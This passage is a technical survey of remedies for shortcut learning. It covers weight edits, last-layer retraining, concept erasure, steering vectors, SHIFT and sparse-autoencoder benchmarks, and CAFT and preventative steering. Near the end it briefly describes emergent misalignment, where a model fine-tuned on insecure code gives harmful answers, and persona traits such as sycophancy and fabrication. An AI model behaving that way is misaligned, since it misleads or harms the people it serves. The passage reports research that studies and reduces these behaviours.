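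The single-weight edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift, which tests telling cats from dogs against unfamiliar backgrounds. Hakemi and colleagues list DFR at 92.9%, 88.3% and 72.8% on the same datasets, so the edit does about as well on Waterbirds, worse on CelebA and better on MetaShift.

They present the method as free of group annotations, but it still requires labels for the spurious feature. They trained the copy's last layer on 16,788 images for Waterbirds and 202,599 for CelebA. The second figure is the size of the entire CelebA dataset, so it presumably includes the test images. Choosing ρ also requires group labels, because the search stops when a different group becomes the worst-performing one. Training the copy's last layer is similar in scale to DFR, so the method's main advantage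 over DFR is that it changes so little of the deployed network.

Editing a single weight may also be too imprecise when features overlap. In a classifier of odd and even digits, Hakemi and colleagues could remove most digits individually but not the 3, probably because it shares most of its features with the 8.

### A few corrective updates

A whole network can be retrained from its existing weights instead of from scratch. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how much effect a few counterexamples have. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then continued training with a faint square in the corner of every car picture. Adding the same square to test pictures of things other than cars then changed 33.5% of the predictions, compared with 1.2% before the network was trained on the square.

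They then trained the network further on a small set of corrective images. Half showed other things with the square, correctly labelled, and half showed cars without it. The share of changed predictions fell to about 20% with 10 images, 10% with 50, and 6% with 200. With 50 images, accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Training on the same images without any squares lowered the share of changed predictions only to about 25%, however many images were used, so much of the benefit came from the counterexamples. With 50 images, this difference was in the same direction for all five networks tested.

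The update needs few new labels, but it takes more computing than one would expect from so few. Each update also replayed 5,000 ordinary training images in each of five rounds, which adds up to half a pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. Zhang and colleagues also knew what the marker was and could paste it onto any picture, which is harder with a feature such as gender or a natural background.

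The same updates did little harm to networks that had never learned the shortcut. None lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

### Undoing the change

A hook doesn't change the weights, so switching it off restores the original predictions exactly. One can also apply it to only some inputs, as reactive correction does.

A new last layer is almost as easy to undo, if someone kept the old one. For a two-class ResNet-50, that means storing 4,098 numbers, about 16 kilobytes. Because the old and new layers take the same activation as input, a system can compute both sets of scores for an image and choose between them. Undoing edits to individual weights requires only a record of each changed weight's position and old value.

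Folded ablation is harder to reverse, because W′ no longer contains what the edit removed. Knowing r is not enough. One also has to store the row rᵀW for each edited matrix, and then

W = W′ + r(rᵀW)

restores the original, up to rounding. For the output matrices of a ViT-B/16, these rows come to (768 + 3,072) × 12 = 46,080 numbers, a tiny fraction of the network's 86 million weights. The edits to the constants and the initial embedding need similar records.

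Undoing an edit also requires knowing that someone made it. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which applies steering to robots, warns that a steered model can be hard to distinguish from an unmodified one by its actions alone. It recommends logging every edit as part of the system's specification.

Undoing full retraining, including corrective updates, requires a stored copy of the whole original network. The copy takes up about 100 megabytes for a ResNet-50, so storage is rarely a problem. Retraining also changes the activations, which is a bigger problem because it affects everything built on the old ones, including steering vectors, autoencoders, probes that monitor the model, and other classifiers that use the same embeddings.

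*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes training the image network DINOv2 with a penalty for relying on the background. When the penalty covered one fixed direction, the network came to encode the background along another, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. Ordinary training barely moved the direction. Some penalties left the original probe almost as accurate as before, while others reduced its accuracy to chance. Retraining therefore does not always break older tools, but each one needs testing and often refitting.

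### Who can apply each remedy

Someone who receives only predictions from a model that another organisation runs cannot apply any of these remedies. Someone with access to the final embeddings can train a new last layer on them, with or without first erasing a concept from them. Steering at earlier layers requires both the weights and software that can change activations while the model runs. Folding the edit into the weights helps when the weights are available but the deployment software cannot make such changes.

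*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* addresses cases where someone has a finished model but not its training data. The labelled images its method uses may come from deployment, but the gradient step requires access to the network's internals.

Rebalancing and group DRO require the training data and the means to retrain the network, which often only the developer has. Hakemi and colleagues point out that users are often the first to notice a shortcut, after the model is in service. These users may therefore be able to edit the model but not retrain it.

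## Which remedy still works when the data shift again?

After someone corrects a Waterbirds classifier and puts it into use, new photographs can differ from the old ones in three ways. The same backgrounds may come in a different mix, for example with landbirds appearing on water more often. The backgrounds themselves may look different, for example if the lakes have frozen. Or the label may no longer be linked to a feature that nobody annotated, such as the lighting. Researchers designed most remedies for the first case, and the evidence for the other two is thinner and less encouraging.

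### The same backgrounds in a different mix

When only the mix of groups changes, accuracy within each group stays the same. Average accuracy on the new data is then

Σ_g π_g A_g

where π_g is the new share of group g and A_g is the model's accuracy on it. This average cannot fall below the lowest A_g, so worst-group accuracy is a guarantee against this kind of shift. On Waterbirds with 90% matching pictures, JSE left all four groups with similar accuracy, so its average would barely depend on the mix. LEACE left landbirds on land far behind the other groups, so a collection made up mostly of those would lower its average considerably.

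The guarantee no longer holds if the pictures within a group change too. Holstege and colleagues argue that deleting the spurious directions then has an advantage over reweighting, because a label such as "water" is a coarse summary of a feature, such as how much water is visible. Reweighting protects against changes in how the bird relates to the label, while deleting the feature from the activations should protect against changes in how the bird relates to the feature.

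Their best evidence comes from synthetic data. Each example is a vector of 20 normally distributed numbers, including a spurious feature s and a core feature c, which have correlation ρ in the training data and are uncorrelated in the test data. The label y is random, with P(y = 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−3c)), and the spurious label a depends on s in the same way. Because the labels are random, even the best possible classifier would be right only about 84% of the time.

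One can work out why balancing the groups goes wrong here. In the original data, the log-odds of y = 1 are 3c, and s adds nothing once c is known. If each group gets a weight w_ya, the log-odds become

3c + log( [w₁₁ P(a = 1 | s) + w₁₀ P(a = 0 | s)] / [w₀₁ P(a = 1 | s) + w₀₀ P(a = 0 | s)] )

At ρ = 0.9, y and a agree in about 74% of the examples, so balancing gives each minority example about 2.8 times as much weight as a majority example. When s is large, a is almost certainly 1, and the added term is log(w₁₁/w₀₁), or about −1. Balancing therefore trains the classifier to count a large s as evidence against y = 1, the same reversed reliance that erasure can cause. The measured accuracies fit this account, since group weighting at ρ = 0.8 scored about 78% on the majority groups and 86% on the minority groups.

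| Method | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.8 | 78.5 | 68.4 |
| Group weighting | 78.3 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| Group subsampling | 78.2 | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 78.6 | 68.4 |
| LEACE | 64.6 | 57.4 | 51.0 |
| JSE | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

*Worst-group accuracy on the synthetic data, in per cent.*

JSE's performance barely declines, as the argument implies. But LEACE also deletes a direction and performs worst, so the benefit depends on deleting the right one. The synthetic data also suit JSE unusually well, because the two features are exactly at right angles, as the method assumes.

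On real images, JSE's advantage disappears when the correlation is very strong. When 95% of the pictures fit the correlation, JSE's worst-group accuracy was 83.3% on Waterbirds and 71.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.4% and 76.2% for group weighting. Holstege and colleagues suspect that JSE had too few exceptions to tell the two features apart. The benchmarks' design probably matters too, because their training and test sets differ mainly in how many pictures come from each group, which is the change group weighting guards against.

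JSE may still be useful when few new labels are available after a shift. It can estimate the spurious directions from a small labelled subset, then fit the last layer to all the data. With 500 images labelled for the spurious feature, JSE had higher worst-group accuracy on average than group weighting on both datasets. With 1,000 or 1,500 labels, group weighting did better on CelebA.

### The same feature with a new appearance

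Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a last layer trained to ignore some backgrounds will also ignore unfamiliar ones. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted three new last layers for ImageNet-9, a subset with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images. They trained the baseline layer on ordinary pictures, a second only on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, and a third on both. All three layers were new, so any difference between them comes from the training data.

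The baseline scored 92% on objects against black but 86% on objects with random backgrounds. Both of the other layers improved on these scores and also did better when the backgrounds were paintings, which none of the layers had trained on. When the background of a test picture changed, the baseline kept its prediction 87.5% of the time, and the layer trained on both kinds of picture did so 93.1% of the time. However, five of the seven replacement backgrounds were plain colours. The correction does carry over to new backgrounds, probably because random backgrounds cover many kinds of scene. A correction fitted only to lakes and forests might carry over less well.

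Retraining on random backgrounds left much of the reliance on backgrounds in place. On pictures with random backgrounds, the baseline model predicted the background's class instead of the object's 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% after retraining.

The gain was also specific to backgrounds. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the ResNet-50's new layers improved slightly when trained on all 45,000 images, but a ViT's did not improve.

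When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it by texture. Shape bias is the share of such images that a model classifies by shape. In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tried to raise shape bias by fitting a new last layer to Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which an artistic filter has replaced the original textures. The table compares DFR with training the whole network on the same data. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

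| What was trained, and on which images | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Whole network, stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Whole network, both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| Last layer only, stylised | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| Last layer only, both | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |

*Shape bias and accuracy, in per cent.*

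Retraining only the last layer on stylised images raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% of a network trained on them from scratch. Accuracy fell by 11 points on ordinary images and 3 points on corrupted ones. Training the last layer on both stylised and ordinary images was a better compromise. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points, almost as much as the 3.8 points gained by training the whole network on the same data. On ImageNet-C, it gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the whole network.

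Shape bias predicts these results poorly. The network with by far the highest shape bias did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted images. Another network, trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, had a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's, but did better on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

### Which layers to retrain

The small gain on corrupted images suggests that the last layer is the wrong place to correct them. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this by training a network on one dataset and then fine-tuning a single block of layers on a small labelled sample from another. The best block depended on the shift:

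- For image corruptions, it was the first block. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, tuning it alone beat tuning the whole network by almost three points on average, and it helped with as little as one image per class.
- For new subtypes of a class, such as different vegetables under the label "vegetables", it was a middle block.
- For spurious correlations, it was the last layer. Here the new sample contained equal numbers from each Waterbirds or CelebA group.

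A two-layer network with output v · φ(Bx) shows why. Here B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix M, replacing B with BM⁻¹ restores the original output, whereas changing v usually cannot. If instead every label changes sign, replacing v with −v is enough. Tuning all the layers could find the same solutions, but with little data it may also change layers that were already right. Lee and colleagues proved that in one idealised setting, tuning only the first layer succeeds where tuning all the layers overfits.

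They also tested a vision transformer on two datasets with natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains medical images whose appearance varies between hospitals. FMoW contains satellite images from different years and regions, each labeled as one of 62 types of building or land use.

| Layers tuned | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
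| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

*Accuracy on the shifted data, in per cent.*

Tuning the earliest layer worked best for the hospitals, which differ mainly in lighting, while tuning later blocks worked best for the regions, which differ in the shape and spacing of buildings. The last layer was not a good choice in either case.

When a model adapts without labels, adjusting the wrong layers can greatly reduce its accuracy. Lee and colleagues adjusted a network on each new image to make its prediction more confident, and kept the changes from one image to the next. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 46.5% before any adjustment. It fell to 1.8% when they adjusted every layer, rose to 49.0% when they adjusted only the first block, and did not change when they adjusted only the last layer.

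These results are hard to apply without knowing what kind of shift to expect. Choosing layers automatically, by the relative size of their gradients, beat tuning the whole network but did not beat choosing them by hand.

Concept removal and steering at the final layer probably share the last layer's weakness on corrupted images, because they cannot recover what earlier layers did not compute.

A broader comparison, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also found that training algorithms improved robustness to some kinds of shift but not to others. It introduced SubpopBench, which covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets.

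### Steering vectors on unfamiliar inputs

The most detailed evidence on how steering vectors fail comes from language models. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's behaviour or opinions, each with two possible answers. They tested two chat models that are now old, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each set, they computed the average difference in activations between the answer that shows a behaviour and the one that does not. They then added λ times this vector at a middle layer and recorded

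m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

Steerability is the slope of m as λ rises from −1.5 to 1.5. It should be positive for every question, but in several sets it was negative for almost half of them, so steering pushed the model the wrong way on those questions. A fixed shift can fail like this at an earlier layer, but not at a classifier's final layer.

Steering was also subject to shortcuts. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" marked the answer that showed the behaviour, but steering still worked much better in some datasets when that answer was A, and in others when it was B. The letter, along with whether the answer was "Yes" or "No", explained much of the variation in steering's effect between questions in some datasets and little in others. Balancing the data, the usual remedy for a shortcut in a classifier, was not enough to prevent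 this.

They also applied the vectors under new prompts that instructed the model to show or avoid the behaviour. Question sets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average, especially for Qwen. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and new prompts, but this relationship was weak. This is a problem because people want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do.

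Braun (2025), in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for measurements that could predict, before steering, where it would fail. The experiments used Llama-2-7b and 36 similar question sets. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on 3% to 50% of the questions, depending on the set. Two measures predicted the sets on which steering would be unreliable.

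The first is directional agreement. If Δᵢ is the difference in activations for the i-th pair of answers, the steering vector v is the average of all the Δᵢ, and

directional agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ (Δᵢ · v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the vector v. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, and v is short. The individual differences were about twice as long as v in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences within a set had the same length, agreement would be about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

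The other measure, d′, describes how well the two kinds of answer separate along v:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½ (s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the two kinds of answer along v, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of those positions. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 98% of answers correctly at d′ = 4 but only 69% at d′ = 1. Larger values of both measures were associated with stronger effects and fewer questions moving in the wrong direction.

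Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. They produced different vectors, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly more reliable, and sets that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with the others. More data would probably not help much, since in most sets a vector trained on 150 pairs was already close to one trained on 500. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which exaggerates the similarity somewhat.

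Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction that a constant shift could follow. In the least steerable sets, the two kinds of answer overlapped along v, but linear discriminant analysis, which also takes the spread of the data into account, found a direction that separated them completely. This does not show that v missed a better direction, because the analysis used 1,000 points with 4,096 entries each, and a linear classifier can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, whether or not the direction is meaningful.

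These predictors take little extra work to compute, because they use only activations that one has to collect anyway. Someone steering an image classifier could compute both from pairs of pictures that show the same bird on two backgrounds. However, Braun tested only one language model, and the results are correlations, so a high score on either measure does not guarantee success.

### When there is more than one shortcut

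A remedy aimed at a classifier's reliance on backgrounds does not address its reliance on lighting, and may increase it. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. A plausible reason is that when a model can no longer use one easy cue, it can still reduce its loss by using any other cue that predicts the label. Their experiments covered training methods, including group DRO and last-layer retraining, but not steering or concept removal.

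Holstege and colleagues ran a small test of removal with two shortcuts in the task of recognising blond hair in CelebA. One shortcut was gender, which matched the label in 80% of the training pictures. The other was glasses, since only 18% of the people wearing them were blond. They used JSE to remove the directions for one or both features and compared the results with group weighting over all eight combinations of hair, gender and glasses.

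| Method | Worst group by gender | Worst group by glasses | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.8 | 64.0 | 83.7 |
| JSE, gender removed | 80.0 | 71.8 | 86.0 |
| JSE, glasses removed | 68.6 | 74.2 | 84.0 |
| JSE, both removed | 78.7 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Group weighting, eight groups | 79.4 | 78.7 | 84.5 |

*Accuracy, in per cent.*

Removing one shortcut did not make the other worse here. Removing gender raised the worst-group accuracy for glasses by eight points, perhaps because more men than women in the photographs wear glasses, so the two features share some directions. Removing both features was no better than removing gender alone. Group weighting did best on glasses, but the test set contains only 30 blond people with glasses, so one photograph changes accuracy on that group by more than three points.

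Group weighting needs labels for both features, and it becomes impractical as features are added because each two-valued feature doubles the number of groups. Ten such features and two labels would make 2,048 groups, and the 4,500 training pictures in this experiment would average about two per group. JSE estimates directions for one feature at a time, so it does not need examples of every combination, but somebody still has to name and label each feature.

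## What changes for large language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its final layer scores every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, that layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, compared with 4,098 parameters in the new last layer for a two-class ResNet-50. Balancing groups across 32,000 possible labels is impractical, and refitting the layer on sentences about nurses and plumbers would also change what the model writes about everything else. Fine-tuning the whole network carries the same risk on a larger scale. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, describe fine-tuning as powerful but expensive, with changes spread across the weights in ways that are hard to interpret.

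LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection give the same predictions if the final layer is refitted without regularisation. Steering leaves that layer frozen, so the three methods can have different effects.

### Choosing a projection for a frozen layer

Holstege and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with sentences about people in various professions, which the model could continue with "he" or "she". Some professions suggest a gender only by stereotype, while words like "waitress" specify it by definition. The researchers wanted the model to stop relying on the stereotypes but keep using the factual cues. They measured reliance on each cue by how much it multiplies the odds of one pronoun over the other, so a factor of 1 means the cue has no effect.

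| Edit | Stereotype factor | Factual factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.7 |
| SAL | about 0.8 | 5.9 |
| LEACE | about 0.8 | 12.1 |
| SPLINCE | about 0.8 | 24.3 |

All three edits removed the stereotype equally well, but they slightly overcorrected. A factor below 1 means that the stereotype now counts a little in the wrong direction. For factual gender, SAL cut the factor by more than half, LEACE cut it by about a quarter, and SPLINCE raised it by about half.

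The increase probably comes from how SPLINCE preserves covariance with the label. Stereotyped and factual gender overlap in the activations, so removing one removes part of the other, and SPLINCE stretches what remains to make up for the loss. Refitting the next layer could shrink its weights to compensate, but if the layer is frozen, the larger values act as stronger evidence. This is probably harmless for pronouns, but where the model's confidence matters, it would be worth checking whether the edit has made the model overconfident.

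Sparse autoencoders offer another way to separate a stereotype from related knowledge. Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected directions in Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, and checked whether it could still recognise demographic groups. Switching off directions chosen by their effect on the model's output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without lowering accuracy at recognising demographics from names. For education-related bias, choosing directions by correlation worked better. The best selection rule therefore depends on the bias, so anyone using this method would need to test both.

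### SHIFT: letting a person choose what to switch off

Language models can also serve as classifiers if a small final layer replaces the one that predicts tokens. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such a classifier to study the worst case for most remedies, in which the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. They kept only the biographies of male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

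When label and gender always coincide in the labelled data, two of the four groups are empty, so group balancing and DFR cannot be used. Linear concept removal also fails, because the covariances of label and gender with the activations are identical up to sign, and an edit that sets one to zero also sets the other to zero. Distinguishing "professor" from "man" requires information from outside the labelled data.

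In SHIFT (short for "sparse human-interpretable feature trimming"), that information comes from a person:

1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations, using the biased biographies.
2. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder direction contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep the most important ones.
3. Have someone look at the texts on which each of these directions is most active and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
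4. Switch off the directions judged irrelevant.
5. Optionally, refit the classifier on the same biased biographies with those directions switched off.

Measuring every contribution exactly in step 2 would take a separate run of the model for each direction. Marks and colleagues instead approximate the effect of setting a coefficient f to zero by

m(0) − m(f) ≈ −f × (average slope of m between 0 and f)

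where m is the classifier's loss. They average the slope over ten points, because the slope at f alone gives poor estimates for some early parts of the network.

For Pythia-70M, a small language model, this left 67 directions to inspect. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, they switched off 43 of 46. The table gives accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

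| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random directions off | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitting | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
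| Directions chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

*Accuracy, in per cent.*

With refitting, SHIFT came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced biographies, although nobody had labelled any exceptions. The person's choices were about as good as choices made with gender labels, better on Pythia's worst group and slightly worse on Gemma's. Random directions had no effect, so the judgement in step 3 mattered.

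On Gemma, the edit alone reached only 50.0% on the worst group. It removed nearly all reliance on gender but also damaged the classification of professions. Refitting the classifier repaired that damage. Refitting on biased data would normally restore the shortcut, but it didn't here because the edited activations carry little usable information about gender. DFR instead keeps the activations and changes the data.

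With SHIFT, people label directions instead of examples, which is much less work when there are only 67 directions. But labelling directions is more subjective, since two people may disagree about whether a direction is relevant. SHIFT also requires a trained autoencoder for each part of the model it edits.

### How hard was the test?

A later post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, gives reasons to doubt that this result would carry over to harder cases. Ten of the 55 directions that Marks and colleagues switched off in Pythia came from the embeddings, where the model has looked up each word but not yet processed its context. Switching off just those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to SHIFT's 76.0%, while switching off only the other 45 gave 58.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from directions that detect particular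 words.

If so, one could delete the gendered words instead. The post tests this by removing pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. The classifier needed no autoencoder and reached 93.7% accuracy on average and 89.2% on the worst group, the same as SHIFT with refitting.

The comparison slightly favors deletion. The 93.7% comes from activations at layer 1, while Marks and colleagues used layer 4, where deleting words gave an average of only 86.5%. But the main objection holds, because a gender shortcut that a list of pronouns can remove does not need a sophisticated remedy. There is no such list of words for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The author concludes only that this dataset is too simple to show whether SHIFT is a good method.

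### A standard score for autoencoders

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal, or SCR. It starts from a linear classifier that has learned a shortcut, switches off the k autoencoder directions most closely linked to the spurious feature, and measures accuracy on the intended task. No person inspects the directions. The test needs only stored activations, so one can run it on hundreds of autoencoders. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the score as

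SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_best − A_base)

Here A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after the edit, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. A score of 0 means the edit did not improve accuracy, and a score of 1 means it raised accuracy to A_best. SHIFT's results on Pythia before refitting would give a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

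Scores on the benchmark itself are much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports these averages from repeated runs:

| Directions switched off | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SCR score | 0.045 | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.241 |

Even with 500 directions turned off, the edit closed less than a quarter of the gap. Going from 100 to 500 added almost nothing, so the remaining reliance probably isn't spread over a few more directions that the selection missed. The result differs from SHIFT's partly because Marks and colleagues edited many places in the network and chose the directions by hand, whereas SCR uses one autoencoder at one layer. The SHIFT dataset was also unusually easy.

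SCR is fairly repeatable, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 to 0.007 across runs. But when the same paper checked its software against published results, its score for 500 directions was 0.042 lower than the published one, so small differences between papers may not mean much.

The type of autoencoder also matters. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and the Matryoshka autoencoder did best on SCR. It trains nested sets of directions so that the smallest set must already give a rough reconstruction. It was slightly worse than its rivals at reconstructing activations, the property most designers had tried to improve. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) also found that autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's predictions, rather than its activations, did notably worse on SCR although they preserved the predictions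 about equally well. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has put a shortcut into directions of its own.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tried to improve the directions themselves. An autoencoder uses one vector to detect each feature and another to write it back into the activation, and ordinary training allows the two to be almost unrelated. Brzozowski and Chung forced the inner product of the two vectors to equal 1 for every feature. This raised SCR on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity they tested. On Gemma-2-2B it helped only when more than about 110 directions were active per token, and ordinary training did slightly better below that. Most people who want interpretable directions use between 20 and 200 active directions per token. The method takes little extra compute, but its benefit for removing shortcuts from the larger model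 is uncertain.

SCR compares autoencoders only with each other, not with LEACE or DFR. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks.

### Editing activations only during fine-tuning

Another approach is to steer the model while fine-tuning it, and then use the finished model without any edit. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), Casademunt and colleagues (2025) find directions for unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations throughout training. With one direction r of length one, the next layer receives

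h′ = (I − rrᵀ)h

By the chain rule, the gradient that flows back to h also has no component along r, so fine-tuning doesn't train the earlier layers to write more of the concept there. The next layer's input has no component along r either, so its weights don't learn to use one. When the edit stops, the component comes back, but fine-tuning has not trained the model to rely on it.

CAFT was tested on three fine-tuning tasks, including emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of ten without changing the training data or lowering performance on the narrow task. Emergent misalignment resembles the problems people have with language models more closely than sorting nurses from professors does. The Alignment Forum post counts CAFT among the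 promising successors to SHIFT, but describes the settings as still "fairly toy".

The weakness is that the model may learn the same concept along a direction that nobody removed. This happened when a penalty on DINOv2 covered one fixed background direction, and recomputing the direction during training solved the problem.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) computes difference-of-means steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Fine-tuning on flawed data tends to push a model along such a vector. The paper's preventative steering adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning rather than removing it. Because the added vector already shifts the model in that direction, training puts less pressure on the weights to change.

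Suppose the training data favour a shift of 5 units along the vector. If the edit supplies 4, the weights only have to learn the remaining 1, which is the only shift left when the edit is switched off. If the edit supplies 7, the weights learn a shift of −2. The edit's strength therefore needs tuning, as in ordinary steering. Chen and colleagues found that preventative steering limited the growth of unwanted traits and preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector from the finished model.

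Both methods take about as much compute as an ordinary fine-tuning run and add none when the model answers. They help with a shortcut the model already has only if someone is going to fine-tune the model again anyway.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Users can also prompt a language model to behave differently. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same task, in which the model must follow an instruction while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score greatly reduces it. For example, an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0.2 gets 0.5 overall.

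Bao and colleagues collected earlier results and added their own:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | not tested |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| Autoencoder direction | not tested | 0.546 | not tested |
| Trained vector, all tokens | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

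*Overall score, from 0 to 2.*

The difference of means, the usual source of steering vectors for image classifiers, did worst by a wide margin. Prompting was clearly best on Gemma-2-9B and nearly tied with the best trained vector on Qwen. Bao and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it trains a small edit to the activations without changing the model's weights. The table therefore doesn't show whether steering beats changing the weights. AxBench also measures how well a method adds a concept, and a method could do that well but still be poor at stopping a model from relying on one.

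### Training the vector

Gradient descent produces the trained vectors in the table. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts a direction v and strength α so that adding αv to the activations makes example responses more likely. Bao and colleagues used 72 examples per concept.

Earlier methods trained only v and then searched for a good α, which meant generating hundreds of responses for every vector. Even after this search, vectors trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored just 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B, so a later method varied the strength during training. Training v and α together makes the search unnecessary, but only with suitable learning rates. One training step changes αv by

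(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

The Adam optimiser rescales gradients, so α changes by roughly its learning rate η_α, and each entry of v by roughly η_v. The last term then has entries of about η_α η_v. To keep this product the same size in models with longer activations, one rate has to rise as the other falls. Bao and colleagues make η_α proportional to √n and η_v to 1/√n, where n is the length of the activation. They still tune the constants by trial, but once per layer instead of once per vector. With the same training objective, learning α jointly raised the score of all-token vectors from 0.663 to 0.736 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.798 to 0.919 on Qwen.

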